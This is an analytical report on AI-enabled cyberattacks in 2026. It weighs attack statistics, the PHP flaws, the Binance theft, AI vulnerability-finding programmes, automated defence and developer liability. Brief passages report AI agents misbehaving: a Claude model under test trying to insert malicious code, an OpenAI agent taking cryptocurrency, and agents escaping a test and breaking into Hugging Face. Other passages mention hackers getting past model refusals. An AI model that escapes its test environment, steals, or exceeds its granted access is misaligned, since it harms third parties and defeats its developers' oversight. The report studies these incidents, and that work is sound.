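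As another test, researchers could pick a type of attack that open models could not carry out before a certain release, and compare how often it occurred in the months before and after. They would have to allow for closed models improving at the same time and for investigators getting better at detecting AI. Studying several releases would be more reliable than studying one, especially if the attacks rose soon after each open model appeared and not when a closed model of similar ability had come out half a year earlier.

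The defenders' side would be easier to test. Researchers could give the same attack log to many security teams and randomly assign each team an ordinary closed model, a closed model with special access for defenders, or an open model on its own machines. They could then measure how quickly and accurately each team worked out what the intruder had done. If special access worked as well as an open model, it would make sense to respond to refusals by making that access easier to get. If special access still led to refusals or long waits for approval, defenders would have a much better argument for open models.

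Such a trial should include small organisations as well as security companies. A hospital with two IT staff may be unable to run a large open-weight model, while an attacker with one working copy can use it against hundreds of hospitals.

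## Whether attacks are growing, and how much AI contributes

AI agents have broken into many organisations cheaply, but a list of cases can't establish a trend. In Fortune, Forlini attributed a "growing wave" of attacks to new AI models. That description combines three claims: attacks have increased, more of them involve AI, and AI caused the increase.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hackers carried out 1,000 attacks last year, 100 of them with AI, and 1,100 this year, 500 of them with AI. Attacks with AI grew fivefold and now make up almost half of the total, but the total grew by only 10%. AI's contribution depends on what the hackers would have done without it. If they would have carried out all 500 attacks anyway, AI added nothing to the total. If they would have carried out none of them, the total would have fallen to 600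 instead of rising to 1,100.

### Whether there are more attacks

Nobody can count all cyberattacks, because many victims never notice or report them. Researchers count software vulnerabilities, and that number has risen steeply. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 18 November that more than 100,000 had been published in 2026. The total for 2025 was 48,448, according to Tenable's *Why the approaching flood of vulnerabilities changes everything*. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the rise both to discovery with AI and to changes in reporting, which can add to the total without making any software less safe.

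Published vulnerabilities also include many found by researchers who want the maker to fix them, so flaws that attackers are known to have used are a closer measure of attacks. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, keeps a list of these exploited flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 additions to that list in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published flaws grew by 45% over the same period.

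VulnCheck's widely quoted figure of 1.4% is the 495 flaws divided by the number published in those six months. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (VulnCheck, 2026) gives 1.9% for the first half of 2025. The ratio isn't quite the share of new flaws that attackers used, because the 495 include flaws published in earlier years. It can also fall while attacks increase, if the number of flaws published grows faster than the number attackers start using.

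Google's figures show faster growth. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google counted an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026. That is a rise of 71%, although the article's summary line gives the rise as "almost 100%".

The two sources disagree less than the percentages suggest, because Google's list is much shorter. The table converts both to half-years.

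| List | Exploited flaws per half-year, before | Exploited flaws per half-year, 2026 | Growth | Extra flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 450 (second half of 2025) | 495 | 10% | 45 |
| Google | 63 (average for 2025) | 108 | 71% | 45 |

The exact match is partly luck, since the periods differ. But if every flaw on Google's list is also on VulnCheck's, the same 45 or so extra flaws could explain both growth rates, and the number of other flaws on VulnCheck's list would have stayed about the same.

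Zero-days, which Google defines as flaws that attackers used before a fix was public, rose less. Woollacott calls the increase from eight a month to 11 marginal. Paganini (2026), in *Google GTIG*, gives Google's totals as 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. At 11 a month, 2026 would end with about 132, a third more than in 2023, which is more than a marginal increase. CrowdStrike reported faster growth than Google, with zero-day exploitation up 42% in the year before its 2026 study, while Google's totals rose by 15% from 2024 to 2025.

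Attackers are therefore probably exploiting more flaws than they did in 2025. It is unclear how many more attacks this means, because they can use one flaw against one company or thousands, and they need no flaw if they have a working password.

### Whether more attacks use AI

Three CrowdStrike figures on attackers' use of AI each measure something different. The first, published in February 2026, is an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025, as Palmer (2026) reported in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*. This count may include attacks that those adversaries carried out without AI. If a gang that makes 100 attacks a year began using AI in 20 of them, the count of AI-assisted attacks would rise by 20, but the count of attacks by AI-enabled adversaries would rise by 100.

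In most of that article's examples, people used AI for part of the work, such as writing phishing emails or inventing consulting firms to approach former US officials. The malware in one Russian campaign contained a language model, but CrowdStrike found that it was not meaningfully more effective than traditional malware. CrowdStrike concluded that attackers used AI to improve existing methods.

Adam Meyers told an interviewer that CrowdStrike had been tracking "something like 26 agentic adversaries" in the previous 30 days, more than in the year before that. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) quotes the remark from CrowdStrike's conference, where the outlet was a paid media partner. The figure is a count of groups, and one group may attack a single company or hundreds. CrowdStrike follows more than 290 named adversaries, so even if all 26 are among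 them, they make up at most about 9%.

The third comes from George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, who appeared on CNBC's *Mad Money* on 2 December. *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that Kurtz was talking about the month before the interview. "AI-assisted" is a broad category, so agents may have run only a small share of those attacks. His statement also can't be compared with the 89%, which is a growth rate for a different year and category.

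Kurtz added that the number of vulnerabilities discovered had risen from 4,000 to 17,000 in a year. He probably meant monthly totals, because the 48,448 flaws in 2025 average about 4,000 a month. If so, his figure of 17,000 is well above the 10,740 that Google counted in August.

Other companies measure what criminals talk about. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found a 67% rise in discussion of AI agents. *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the threat intelligence company Flashpoint tracked more than 22 million illicit discussions involving criminal AI toolkits. These figures show interest, which may come before use, but advertisements and repeated news can inflate them. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) describes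 a study of underground forums by the security company Sophos, in which criminals feared losing work to AI.

Counts of published exploit code have a similar weakness. CIO Dive reported that VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits in 2025, 16.5% more than the year before, and that AI had written much of the additional code. A lot of it did not work. Peterson (2026) adds in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that the most common reason VulnCheck's reviewers reject a project is that it contains no exploit code.

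More attackers are almost certainly using AI than in 2024. The counts all point to an increase, as do logs recovered from several unconnected groups. No published figure reliably measures the share of all attacks that involve AI.

### Which way the counts err

Several kinds of error affect these numbers, and they don't all push the same way.

| Source of error | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting AI-assisted and agentic attacks together | Agentic attacks look more common | One email written with AI may be enough for an attack to qualify |
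| Broader definitions | Growth looks faster | CrowdStrike's threat-hunting study began to include automated attacks in 2026 |
| Better detection | Growth looks faster | Investigators recognise AI use that they once missed |
| AI use that the victim can't see | AI attacks look rarer | A stolen password works the same way whoever typed it |
| Reliance on exposed servers | AI attacks look rarer, and attackers look more careless | Investigators don't find the servers that attackers secure |

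Better detection alone could make the use of AI in attacks appear to grow sharply. Suppose hackers use AI in 400 attacks each year. If investigators recognise a quarter of these in the first year and half in the second, the count doubles from 100 to 200 although the number of attacks is the same. Investigators have probably got better at recognising AI use, since they now know which tools to look for, as Fagerland did after Gambit's report.

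Counts based on exposed servers therefore understate the number of attackers, because the servers reveal only some of them, and overstate growth, because more people are searching for such servers. The analysis of prompt logs that Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines covers cloud-based AI, such as Claude Code and Gemini, so it leaves out hackers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware.

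Some figures mix attacks that use AI with attacks on AI. For example, TechInformed reports CrowdStrike's finding that attackers exploited legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations. Other figures may not count attacks at all. SiliconANGLE reports that AI agents trigger 2.5 times as many of CrowdStrike's detection leads as people do, but a lead is a sign of something worth checking, and a company's own agents may trigger one during ordinary work.

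Security companies usually benefit from high numbers. CrowdStrike's quarterly revenue had just risen by 28% to $1.58 billion when Kurtz called the threat environment probably the worst of his career. He also said that 12,000 versions of ARTEX were in use. That matches the number of copies on GitHub, which is a poor guide to how many people use it in attacks. Kurtz also said that companies without a contract have to wait for help after a breach. This is more informative, because those companies need help whether or not the attacker used AI. But he gave no figures, and the remark also encourages companies to buy a contract.

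VulnCheck has the opposite interest. It sells information about which flaws attackers are using, which is most valuable if nearly all other flaws can wait. Google's interest is harder to determine because it sells both AI and security services.

Figures from insurers or the police would help because people file claims and complaints after a loss, whatever tools the thief used. They would be incomplete, because many companies have no cyber insurance and many victims don't go to the police. The nearest official measure among these sources is the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. It is much stricter than VulnCheck's list. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of its 495 listed flaws against vulnerable machines it had put online to draw attacks, and CISA had added only 12 of those 61. The catalogue also doesn't measure how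 many attacks used each flaw.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, researchers using AI models found two flaws, both about ten years old, in PHP, the programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The Fortune article *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) made them a leading example in its coverage of what some experts were calling "Black October". CISA first said that it had not seen anyone exploit the flaws. Five days later, on 26 October, it added them to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix their systems.

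AI clearly had a part in the discovery. Lake's article does not identify the attackers or their tools, and there are at least three possible explanations:

- The attackers learned of the flaws from the researchers' announcement or the fix and wrote ordinary exploit code.
- They used AI to turn the published information into an exploit, or to find the flaws themselves.
- They already knew about the flaws, and defenders noticed only once they knew what to look for.

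The timing makes the third explanation less likely, since the flaws had existed for a decade and the first known attack on them came within days of the news. That explanation is still possible, because defenders rarely detect attacks on a flaw nobody has described.

If the first explanation is right, AI helped cause these attacks even though no attacker used it, so a survey of attackers' tools would miss its contribution. If the third is right, the attacks would have happened anyway, and the AI-assisted discovery helped expose and stop them.

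Even if the first explanation is right, counting every resulting breach as additional harm from AI would be wrong. Somebody might have found the flaws later without telling PHP's developers, and criminals could then have used them for months before a fix existed. AI may have made some attacks happen sooner and prevented others. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws cheaper to find and exploit but had not sped up defence. He and other experts thought this imbalance might be temporary.

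Lake's other examples come from a wave of disclosures, which can make a month look worse than it was because some of the events happened earlier or did little harm. In July, a Claude model that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated software project, but the maintainers rejected it. An OpenAI agent took cryptocurrency from somebody else's wallet, but the coins were on a test network and had little real value. Anthropic first said that a Claude model had got around a paywall to reach election data in Georgia, then confirmed that the model had used the state's public data site. These incidents raise questions about how AI companies control their agents, but they are poor evidence that criminals are attacking more often.

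### The Binance theft

On 29 October, hackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The next day, before Binance had explained how it happened, Fox Business published *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The expert, Eric Schiffer, saw the theft as a sign of a coming wave of AI hacking.

Binance gave its account on 3 November. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) summarises it as months of infiltration through fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and compromised internal AI tools. The operation began in June. The hackers first compromised two software engineers' computers, then used a third engineer's computer to take the money.

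In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, said only one part of the attack was new. He said the attacker had used one of Binance's own AI tools on 20 October to help reach two more engineers' computers. The other steps, which included a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused login details and a permission that was too broad, did not require an AI model, he said.

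Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026), which presents the remark as blaming AI for the breach. The remark is general and doesn't identify any step of the theft that AI made easier. An exchange also has a reason to prefer blaming AI over Segal's explanation, because an overly broad permission is the exchange's own fault.

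Segal has a commercial interest too, since Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity during video calls, and fake job interviews are the kind of danger it addresses. His argument about AI is still convincing, though limited. Hackers were using fake recruiters and stolen logins long before language models could help, so the theft alone can't demonstrate a new ability.

Attackers may still use a model for a step that doesn't require one. SiliconANGLE reports that CrowdStrike found Famous Chollima, a North Korean group, had built entire fake companies with AI-generated websites, code accounts and email systems. The Binance hackers, whom The Jerusalem Post also describes as North Korean, could have prepared their fake employer in the same way, but Segal noted that there was no public information about what the employer looked like.

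It is also uncertain whether the hijacked AI tool affected the outcome. If the third engineer's computer was one of the two that the hackers reached with the tool's help, the tool was part of the route to the money. But the hackers had already been inside for months and might have found another route without it. The case shows the risk of giving a company's own AI tools too much access, which is a different problem from criminals running agents.

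The Binance theft strongly affects any statistic that measures losses. Suppose all other cryptocurrency thefts in a year came to $2 billion and none involved AI. Counting the Binance theft as an AI attack, which is disputed, would raise AI's share of the losses from zero to 76%.

### The sceptical reading and the reply

The sceptical reading draws on figures from Garrity, who concluded that AI-assisted discovery of flaws had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". The number of published flaws surged, but the number that attackers began to use rose by only 10%. Attackers began using about 200 flaws within a month of publication, close to his figures of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. Only one of those 14 was among the 126 published flaws that he traced to Anthropic's project for finding vulnerabilities.

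The 1.3% is weaker evidence than it looks. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.8% and 2.2%. Garrity compared it with the 1.4% for all flaws, but that figure includes old flaws that attackers had years to exploit. Anthropic announced its project only in April, so many of the AI-found flaws had been public for a short time. VulnCheck's totals imply that about 35,000 flaws were published in the first half of 2026. Attackers used 200 of them, about 0.6%, within a month. Flaws found with AI may therefore have been exploited more often than others of a similar age, though that could simply be because researchers point AI at important software.

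A larger problem is that knowing which tools found a flaw does not show which tools attackers used to exploit it. Most of the agents in the documented campaigns relied on old flaws, weak settings or stolen passwords. An agent that uses a five-year-old flaw against 1,000 companies adds nothing to a list of newly exploited flaws if someone has already exploited it. Garrity's count could therefore stay almost flat during the kind of wave Forlini described.

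His data also end in June. Gambit's card thief began in July, ARTEX became public at the end of that month, and the 1,200-website campaign started in late September. Garrity acknowledged that evidence of exploitation often appears long after a flaw is published, and that the pattern could change as stronger models became widely available.

Google's evidence strengthens the reply. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) wrote in May that attackers were moving from early experiments to "industrial-scale application" of generative AI. It also reported stopping criminals who had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day for a planned mass attack, according to a Fortune item that appears in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. In September, the group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery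 and exploitation. The growth from 10.5 exploited flaws a month to 18 fits that conclusion. The group warns that its zero-day counts change as researchers discover past incidents, so recent figures may be too low.

Attackers have also become faster. In Garrity's data, the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Part of that fall could be because researchers are publishing many more flaws, so more of the flaws available to attackers are new.

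The reply makes a stronger case that the sceptics' measure could miss a wave than that one exists. Google's figures show that exploitation rose while AI improved, but better reporting could have contributed to the rise. Garrity thinks better reporting contributed to an earlier rise, when companies that protect WordPress websites began registering far more flaws in 2024. The documented campaigns are stronger evidence that AI caused some attacks, because it is hard to see how one hacker could have spent 23 hours on each of hundreds of shops without agents. Those campaigns account for hundreds of breaches, but without a total for all breaches, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase they explain.

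Decoy machines could provide a better measure. VulnCheck and CrowdStrike already run them, and a company could keep the same set online for years and count the separate attackers who try to get in each month. It could also record how many change their approach after a failure, as an agent or a patient person would, and how quickly. This count would not depend on victims reporting attacks or hackers leaving their servers open, but it would miss attackers who choose their targets in advance, including the hackers who spent months inside Binance.

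## How security companies, AI developers and governments responded

Companies and governments responded before there was a reliable count of AI attacks. They issued warnings, searched software for flaws that attackers might find, built faster defences and argued about who should pay when an AI agent breaks into a computer. The search for flaws has the most detailed public record so far.

### The open letter

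OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* appeared on 27 August 2026 with more than 100 signatories. They predicted that attacks using AI would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months, and said defenders had "a limited window" to prepare. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, along with security companies such as CrowdStrike and financial companies such as Citigroup and Visa.

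The signatories want every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses as urgently as it would respond to a serious incident. Where a fix would interrupt an essential service, they recommend protecting the system another way. They ask security companies to keep testing their products against the most capable models and to help operators of critical infrastructure install those products. They want governments to pay to protect essential services that lack staff or money, and to speed up programmes that give trusted defenders access to restricted models. They ask AI developers for model access, training and "significant funding", among other things.

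The letter committed its signatories to no deadlines, spending or measurable targets, according to SiliconANGLE, citing Axios. The signatories suggested ways to measure progress, such as how quickly defenders contain attacks, but set no figures, so it will be hard to tell whether any of them has done its part. The letter also does not propose delaying more capable models or mention the agents that had broken into Hugging Face the month before.

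John Gallagher, a vice president at the security company Viakoo, told SiliconANGLE that an AI developer issuing such a warning while releasing stronger models was "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". Most of the security vendors that signed already sell AI products for defence, which is a reason to be wary of their advice. Gallagher still accepted the technical case for the warning. He mainly disagreed that defenders could quickly repair flaws that had built up over years. In factories and utilities, he said, repair is "glacial", because operators must negotiate a time to stop equipment and may lose a lot of money if it fails to restart.

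Nine days before the letter, three US agencies, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI, published a more specific warning that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers. They named water utilities among the sectors concerned. According to SiliconANGLE, the attackers used the scripts to survey systems and develop their capabilities, so the advisory is evidence more of preparation than of damage.

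### Why finding flaws outruns fixing them

Large software companies have fixed many more flaws since they began using AI to search for them. On 13 October Microsoft, which owns its code and pays people to repair it, released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws, as Krebs reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). That was more than it fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year, and Microsoft attributed the number of discoveries to language models.

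Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April, gives partners access to its Mythos model so that they can look for software flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports what it finds to the people who maintain the code, who are often volunteers. The table uses figures from Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
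| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Patrick Garrity reached a harsher conclusion in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), using Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Most of the remaining entries were duplicates or findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

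KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains that the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have released a fix for, even if they never replied to Anthropic. Garrity counted only the ledger entries marked "fixed". The choice of method affects the trend more than the total. Between early September and November, Garrity's count rose by 15 and the dashboard's by 208. The dashboard's earlier figure was 421, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The dashboard is probably the better guide to repairs. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products.

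Garrity also compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, most of which no maintainer had seen. That total includes every crash or suspicion that Claude produced, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Maintainers have fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, which is a fairer measure of their progress.

Even so, the number of reported but unfixed flaws has tripled since May, from about 1,500 to 4,500. In May, the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes (Openwall, 2026). Since then, Anthropic has reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers have fixed about 100 a month. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the list even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

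Many of the reports are too recent for maintainers to be expected to have dealt with them. But even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still be unfixed after more than five months, unless Anthropic has since withdrawn some of those reports or found them to be duplicates.

With AI, searching for software vulnerabilities takes much less effort than the work that follows. Someone has to reproduce each problem, decide whether an attacker could reach it, write a fix and test that the fix breaks nothing else. Running more copies of a model turns up more possible flaws, but it doesn't increase the number of maintainers who can handle them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked" on people to check its findings.

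Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, received 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck could see 34 of them. Stenberg had rejected 19 of those because they did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and not yet assessed the other nine. A volunteer who had ten hours a week and needed two hours to check each report would take nine weeks to check all 45, before starting any repairs.

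Stenberg's results seem to conflict with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, partly because the outside firms and the maintainers judge different things. A firm counts a bug as real even if it is a duplicate or the maintainer does not plan to fix it, while Stenberg was deciding whether it endangered curl's users. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside firm's review. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, but this still left maintainers to do the checking instead of Anthropic's contractors.

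Maintainers can't rely on Claude's severity ratings to decide which findings to handle first. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity's September review. Since late October, the curl project has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues because of what it called an "avalanche".

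Checking flaws more carefully before reporting them might get more of them fixed. KIberblick's own AI search reported 120 flaws in 15 projects after checking each one, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That is eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's average of 7.5, so the number of reports per project alone does not explain the difference in repairs. However, KIberblick is promoting its own service, and the projects it searched may have had unusually active maintainers or more time to respond.

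Checking a flaw takes time, and somebody else, including an attacker, may find it in the meantime. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet reported many flaws it has confirmed, because it lacks the capacity. In 18 cases, the project had already fixed the flaw by the time Anthropic's report arrived. So far, Garrity has found attackers using only two of the 442 published flaws that he traces to Anthropic.

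### Getting fixes installed

A fix protects only the machines whose owners install it. Moody's, the credit rating company, found that known exploited flaws take a median of 87 days to patch, as Poireault reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026). Attackers are often much faster. Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, covers a study by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers used high-severity flaws within three days on average. The two studies probably cover different flaws, so the difference between the two figures is not a reliable measure of how long machines are exposed.

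*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms, in which 86% to 97% of the serious flaws still open were more than 90 days old. This figure may make repair look slower than it is, because it counts only open flaws. For example, a company that had ten new serious flaws each month, fixed nine within weeks and never fixed the tenth would have 24 open flaws after two years. Of these, 21 (88%) would be more than 90 days old, even though the company had fixed 90% of all its flaws quickly. The old flaws are still dangerous, because an agent can try them as easily as new ones.

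Microsoft's large releases also create work for its customers, whose security teams often test updates before installing them across a network. Few of the flaws are urgent, however. Krebs quotes Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, who counted only 26 Microsoft flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities for the year, when Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000, and advised teams to start with those 26. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) similarly recommends ranking flaws by the likelihood of an attack, how exposed the system is and how far the damage could spread.

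### Automated defence

Defenders want software that responds to attacks automatically because people may be too slow. The attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure took 12 minutes, less time than an analyst might need to read the alerts and phone a colleague. Software could cut off a computer or disable an account within seconds.

CrowdStrike has been adding AI to its products. In April it announced that it was using Claude Opus 4.7 to find and repair its customers' vulnerabilities (CrowdStrike, 2026). According to *AI-based cyberattacks reshape cybersecurity* (Veiga, 2026), CrowdStrike's SafeMind system, which followed in September, came with automated "red and blue teaming". One side attacks a company's systems while the other defends them, so the company can find out what its defences miss.

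On 8 October Anthropic (2026) launched a programme to protect critical infrastructure, starting with power grids, water systems and transport networks. It offers defenders AI models, on-site engineers and research on attackers. Its 11 partners include CrowdStrike and the industrial group Hitachi, according to *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026). The on-site engineers could help with the problem Gallagher described, because defenders with a better model may still not know when a pump can safely stop. Constantin also quotes a warning that these systems are "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

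The programme is too new for anyone to know whether it works. When Anthropic announced it, the company admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. There have been individual successes. For example, Anthropic reported that Mythos helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account.

Automated responses can also do harm by locking out legitimate users, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity. Suppose a company has 100,000 logins a day, ten of them by attackers. A system that catches all ten but misjudges one legitimate login in 1,000 will also lock out about 100 employees or customers, so more than nine in ten of the logins it blocks will be legitimate.

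Whether that is acceptable depends on what a mistake costs. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *D* the damage that a quick response prevents and *C* the cost of interrupting legitimate work, acting automatically is worthwhile when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. Suppose, for illustration, that *D* is $50,000 and *C* is $200 for a laptop, while *D* is $1 million and *C* is $100,000 for a water pump. Acting automatically is then worthwhile when the chance of a real attack is above about 0.4% for the laptop and about 9% for the pump. A company might therefore let software disconnect laptops but require a person's approval before it stops a pump.

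Security software can also cause widespread damage because it has deep access to many machines. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No attack was involved, but an AI defender with the same access could repeat a wrong decision across as many machines. Attackers could also provoke a wrong decision, for example by imitating an attack from the accounts of the staff who would otherwise stop them.

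### What the owner of a small website can do

Most small websites have no security team. CISA's *Secure Our World* campaign recommends four precautions for people and small businesses: strong passwords, a second login step such as a code on a phone, prompt software updates and caution with phishing messages. The first three would have stopped or slowed many of the agents described earlier, which relied heavily on old flaws and on stolen or easily guessed passwords.

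Anyone can also use CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities for free. It shows which flaws to fix first, but leaves out many that attackers use. CISA's three-day deadline for repairing the PHP flaws did not apply to shop owners, but they faced the same danger. Owners who rent space from a hosting company may be unable to update PHP themselves, but they can ask the company whether it has done so.

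Automatic updates suit most small sites. An update occasionally breaks a page, but an old flaw is a greater risk to a site that nobody checks for weeks. Junfeng Yang told Lake that AI might one day apply urgent fixes without interrupting a website. Owners should also keep a backup that an attacker who takes over the website cannot delete, since the card thief's agents erased some victims' data. Taking down old sites and unused login pages also helps, because persistent agents look for them.

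### When a developer's own agents break in

When a developer's own agent carries out an attack nobody ordered, there is no outside criminal to blame. Joseph Steinberg, a cybersecurity consultant, told Lake that "the parties that own it should be held responsible criminally" when an AI hacks. He called it "insane" to treat the AI as an autonomous being, and pointed out that its owners receive the profits. He also thinks such incidents are easy to avoid by testing models on machines without internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute, where a test went wrong, has since decided to run tests of that kind offline until it has stronger controls.

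The developer decides how to run a test and when to stop it, and the victim usually has no say. Liability would give the developer a reason to spend more on preventing escapes. OpenAI, for instance, had continued its tests after two earlier warnings about its agents.

Criminal charges are harder to justify than compensation. The main US computer-crime law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and OpenAI's staff did not intend the break-in. Prosecutors would need a law that also covers recklessness, or one that punishes companies regardless of fault. Fear of prosecution might also make companies less willing to report incidents or run tests that could reveal dangerous behaviour. A law could reduce this problem by requiring companies to report incidents and lowering the penalties for prompt reports.

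California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The earlier warnings support the allegation, but the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, which favours OpenAI. The case may therefore depend largely on whether OpenAI had to foresee this particular route or only that agents which had already misbehaved might find some way out.

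In Congress, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Victims would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the attack. But developers could also have to pay for accidents that reasonable precautions would not have prevented, which would be hardest on small companies without the money to cover a large claim.

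The word "unintended" would need careful definition. If a customer asks an agent to finish an ordinary programming task and it breaks into another company's server to do so, neither the customer nor the developer intended the break-in. The developer trained the model, but the customer may have given it too much access or ignored its warnings. A court would have to divide responsibility between them or assign all of it to the developer.

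### When a customer uses a model to attack

A criminal who uses an agent to steal has committed the crime, whatever the developer did. The case for also holding the developer liable is that it earns money from the tokens the criminal uses and may be the only company able to see the attack being planned. A developer that had to compensate victims would have a stronger reason to close accounts after refusals like the ones Aurora's hackers got past.

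The main objection to full liability is that developers can't reliably tell attackers from defenders by their requests. Suppose one in 10,000 customers who use a model for security work causes $5 million of damage. Full liability would cost the developer an average of $500 for each of those customers, honest ones included. The developer might raise prices, or it might stop serving them, which would lead to more refusals like those Hugging Face met. Checking who customers are would reduce the problem. Anthropic has moved in this direction by sorting defenders into three levels of access, as Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

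Making developers liable for their customers' misuse would also leave out many attacks. The hacker in the 1,200-website case and VAPOR PANDA used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and an American victim would struggle to collect damages from it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine isn't the developer's customer. If an attacker uses a stolen account, the customer is also a victim.

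A narrower rule would make developers liable only for carelessness, such as leaving an account open after clear signs of an attack. They would not be liable for failing to recognise one ambiguous request among millions. Courts would still have to decide how many warnings are enough, and a developer that monitored its service closely would have more warnings on record than one that did not. Unless the law also required some monitoring, companies could benefit from knowing less about what their customers were doing.
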